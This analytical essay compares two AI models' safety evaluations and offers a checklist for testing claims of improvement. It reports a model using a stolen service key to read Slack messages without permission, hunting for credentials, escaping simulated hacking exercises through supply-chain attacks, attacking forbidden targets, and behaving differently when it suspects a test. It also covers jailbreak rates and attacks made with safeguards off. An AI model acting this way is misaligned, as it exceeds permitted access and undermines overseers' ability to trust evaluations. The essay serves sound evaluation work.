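| Old attacks fail, fresh searches still succeed | The developer fixed only the attacks it knew about | Search for new attacks on both models with the same budget |
| Longer attack times, more incidents | More attempts, more harm from each success, attackers using other models, or better reporting | Find out which model each attacker used |
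| Lower prevalence, worse rare-failure record | Training removed mild failures but not severe ones, or a more capable model does more damage when it fails | Read every severe case and search for others like it |
| Fewer failures in tests, no change in production | The model recognises the tests, or the tests leave out something that real users do | Replay production conversations and compare the rates |
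| Fewer detections, more complaints from outside | People have learned to evade the filter | Audit a random sample of unflagged conversations |

When failures become less prevalent overall but rare, severe ones become more common, the results are easy to misread because prevalence counts every failure equally. Suppose a model produces 100 mild failures per million conversations, each causing one unit of harm, and one severe failure per 100 million, which causes 100,000 units. The expected harm per million conversations is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 units. The next model halves the mild failures and doubles the severe ones, so expected harm nearly doubles to 50 + 2,000 = 2,050 units, even though prevalence falls by about half. A random sample wouldn't reveal the increase in severe failures, since even ten million conversations with either model would probably contain none.

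Sometimes nobody can run the next check, because the company has switched off the old model or keeps its conversations private. It then helps to know which way each measure is biased. If the new model does worse even on a test made from the old model's failures, that is strong evidence of a decline. Since incident counts tend to grow with use, a fall is stronger evidence than a rise, provided detection hasn't got worse. Two measures that rely on the same grader should count for less than two independent ones.

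### Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at work

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly more robust to jailbreaks. It also says Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Whether Astra is safer than Sol depends partly on how it behaves for honest users and partly on what attackers can get from it.

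The best evidence on honest users comes from a deployment simulation. OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. Neither model received a flag at severity 4. If we treat the flags as independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 30% to 69%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Milder flags fell too, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

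One category got worse. Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness more often than Sol in these tasks, which could have made its behaviour look better. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3. This check misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop in flags may be due to missed misbehaviour. For this to explain the whole drop, the monitor's detection rate for severe misbehaviour would have to be less than half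 as high for Astra as for Sol.

The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and the company considers the results more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than among its customers. Other tests also show an improvement, though its size depends on the conditions. OpenAI tested the models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. Without further guidance, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Users normally get a version with instructions about when to ask for confirmation, which lowered the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. The improvement that users would notice is therefore a factor of 2.7 instead of 5.5.

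Two tests of whether Astra respects limits during hacking exercises disagree. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard exercises and placed a second, forbidden target nearby that also held the answer. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a different simulation, in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Astra broke out of that exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by creating false identities to get malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it broke out in 2 of 500. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher figure than the 12% in OpenAI's system card, presumably because the two count different runs or actions.

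All of this happened in a simulation, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in one. AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour. The test still shows that Astra's perfect score on the forbidden target doesn't extend to every kind of limit. We can't tell from it whether Astra is worse than Sol, because OpenAI's card gives no result for Sol. The next check would be to run Sol through the same simulation.

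### Attempts, success rate and harm per success

To judge what attackers can get from Astra, we need to consider more than how often it refuses them. Expected harm from misuse is

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{harm per success}.$$

On OpenAI's jailbreak prompts about hacking, refusals rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra, so failures fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. If the success rate of real attacks fell by the same factor, expected harm would still rise if the number of attempts multiplied by the harm per success grew more than 4.8-fold. For example, if attempts doubled and each success did 2.5 times as much harm, expected harm would be about 4% higher than before.

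That condition is doubtful, partly because attack programs wrote those prompts to beat earlier models, which exaggerates Astra's advantage. Real attackers can also try again. If every attempt were independent and succeeded as often as these prompts did, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time against Sol and 59% against Astra, which reduces the ratio between them from 4.8 to 1.7.

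The factor of 4.8 could also be too small. If an attack needs the model's help with three separate steps, and each request succeeds independently, the chance of getting all three falls from 6.9% to 0.06%, a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran the prompts without the product's filters. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky, and it initially gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. An ordinary customer who gets past a refusal may therefore still be unable to carry out an attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how these protections change the ratio between the two models, so 4.8 is a useful break-even figure but not an estimate of the change in real attacks.

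### How much more damage a success could do

Astra is clearly better at hacking than Sol. OpenAI rated Sol "High", one level below "Critical". A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168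 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, an attacker could afford to try many networks, so the number of attempts might rise along with the harm per success.

AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards for these tests, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. Real networks may also be harder to break into, since nobody was defending the test network during the attacks and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

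Sol never succeeded and Astra always did, so the result doesn't give a ratio to compare with 4.8. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's report on its own tests, shows much smaller differences on short tasks. Average success rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra in finding and exploiting flaws, from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Sol was already close to the maximum on the first two, so they couldn't show much improvement. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that "hardened" means different things in different tests.

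How much more harm a successful jailbreak does with Astra than with Sol also depends on what the attacker wants. Astra may add almost nothing for someone writing phishing emails. But for someone trying to enter a well-defended network, going from certain failure with Sol to regular success with Astra could easily matter more than a fivefold fall in the jailbreak success rate.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tries to measure willingness and ability together for open models. It multiplies how readily a model responds to dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that require similar knowledge. In the two model families it covers, the gap between models with and without safeguards was wider for larger models. The harmless questions are only a stand-in, and a model may do worse on the dangerous ones. Even a perfect score of this kind would leave out how much damage an attack does,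 which depends on the victims' defences.

Attempts are also growing, though not necessarily with Astra. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, when OpenAI released Astra. The timing alone doesn't show that Astra caused the rise. The NCSC attributes lower attack costs largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses. Their software is currently easy to detect, so the count may include a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones.

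This is the pattern in the table where attack times get longer and incidents increase. Better safeguards on Astra don't stop an attacker who uses an open model. Investigators would need to identify the model behind each attack to find out whether Astra has contributed, and illegal resellers make that harder.

### Buying time for defenders

The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are valuable even if attackers eventually get the same abilities elsewhere. Models with a given level of ability quickly become cheaper to build, so keeping all of them well protected will get harder. But if the first models to reach that level are hard to misuse, defenders get an "adaptation buffer", which is time to repair their systems before attackers can use the new abilities cheaply.

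How long this period lasts depends on how far behind the open models are. In December 2025 the institute used outside data to estimate the gap at four to eight months. If the gap stayed the same, open models would match the September version of Astra between January and May 2027. The period could end sooner if a rival company released an equally capable model with safeguards as weak as those of Grok 4.5.

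The time is useful only if defenders use it to improve security. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, found mixed signs in September. Software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates, and no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. But a senior NCSC official warned that defenders couldn't use AI as freely as attackers because ideas for automated defence were not mature enough to rely on. Defenders also need access to capable models to find flaws in their own systems, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow some of that legitimate work.

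The argument is a convincing reason to protect a very capable model well, but it doesn't show that releasing one makes people safer than continuing with Sol would have. A model that nobody outside the company can use helps neither attackers nor defenders, though competitors may release something similar. Anyone who defends the release by citing the adaptation buffer therefore has to show that defenders gain more from having Astra during those months than attackers do.

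### When safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so a developer can train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress in safety.

To test this, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted combination that varied most between models, and then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it. MT-Bench, which developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.787 with the capability score. This was higher than the average correlation of the knowledge and reasoning tests with one another, which was 0.675. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of new safety benchmarks report the benchmark's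 correlation with capability.

A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high. If a model stops giving dangerous medical advice because it knows more medicine, its users are safer. Ren and colleagues object that the gain would have come anyway as models improved, so it shouldn't count as a success for safety research. They also point out that greater ability reduces accidents but increases the harm from deliberate misuse. A benchmark that contains only accidents would show the reduction in accidents but not the added harm from misuse.

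Later work suggests that the correlation between capability and safety depends heavily on which models and tests are chosen. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, finds a correlation of only about 0.10. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds that the correlation between capability and one measure of misalignment shrank from −0.45 to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40. Models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which organisation made them, which fits AISI's finding that robustness to attack has little relation to capability.

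Capability alone probably doesn't explain Astra's higher refusal rate on the hacking prompts. Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but refused only slightly more of them, whereas Astra's refusal rate rose sharply after OpenAI changed its training. In office work and coding, capability may explain more of the improvement, since a model that understands a task better has less need to take shortcuts.

### The verdict on Astra

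Astra is very probably the safer of the two models for a company's ordinary coding work. It did less harm in several kinds of test, including the largest, which gave both models the same tasks. The company should still restrict what Astra can access because of the increase in credential searching and AISI's simulated attacks.

Astra is also harder to misuse on a single attempt, because it resists the jailbreak prompts, Gray Swan's attacks and adaptive attackers better than Sol did. But an attacker who gets past its safeguards gains much more than Sol could have provided.

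The public evidence doesn't establish that Astra's release reduced expected harm in the world. For attacks on well-defended networks, expected harm may well have risen, because the gain in ability is large and the fall in the success rate of real attacks is unknown. "Safer than Sol" fairly describes how Astra behaves in most tests, but not its total risk. Three results could change this verdict: a fresh search for attacks on both complete products with equal budgets, severe-failure rates from Astra's real customers, and an investigation of which models attackers have used.

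### A checklist for claims of improvement

Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that a safety benchmark's value depends less on which benchmark a developer uses than on whether it reports the details, calibrates the measurement and matches it to the claim. A reader can check much of this with the developer's own document:

- **Rewrite the headline as a measurement.** "Better aligned" becomes "34 severe flags instead of 73 on 54,218 internal coding tasks". If the document doesn't contain enough detail to do this, the claim can't be checked.
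- Find the old model's result in the same table, and make sure the developer ran both models with the same inputs, grader and safeguards.
- Turn success rates into failure rates. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures, which may matter more than a rise from 50% to 60%.
- Ask whose failures supplied the test items and whether the developer trained on similar ones. If the old model was the target, look for a test on which neither model was.
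- **Look for what got worse.** Developers often disclose it further down, as OpenAI did with credential searching.
- Check whether the test covers the model alone or the whole product, and whether customers get the same version.
- Check that the monitor or grader can still detect failures in the new model, and whether the model could tell that it was in a test.
- Divide the old failure rate by the new one. If attempts, harm per success or the two together could have grown by more than that factor, the developer hasn't shown that expected harm fell.
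- Look for a test that the developer didn't design, and see whether it includes the old model.
- Decide what you would do if the claim were wrong. If the answer is to restore a safeguard or withdraw access, find out whether that would still be possible after the harm became visible.
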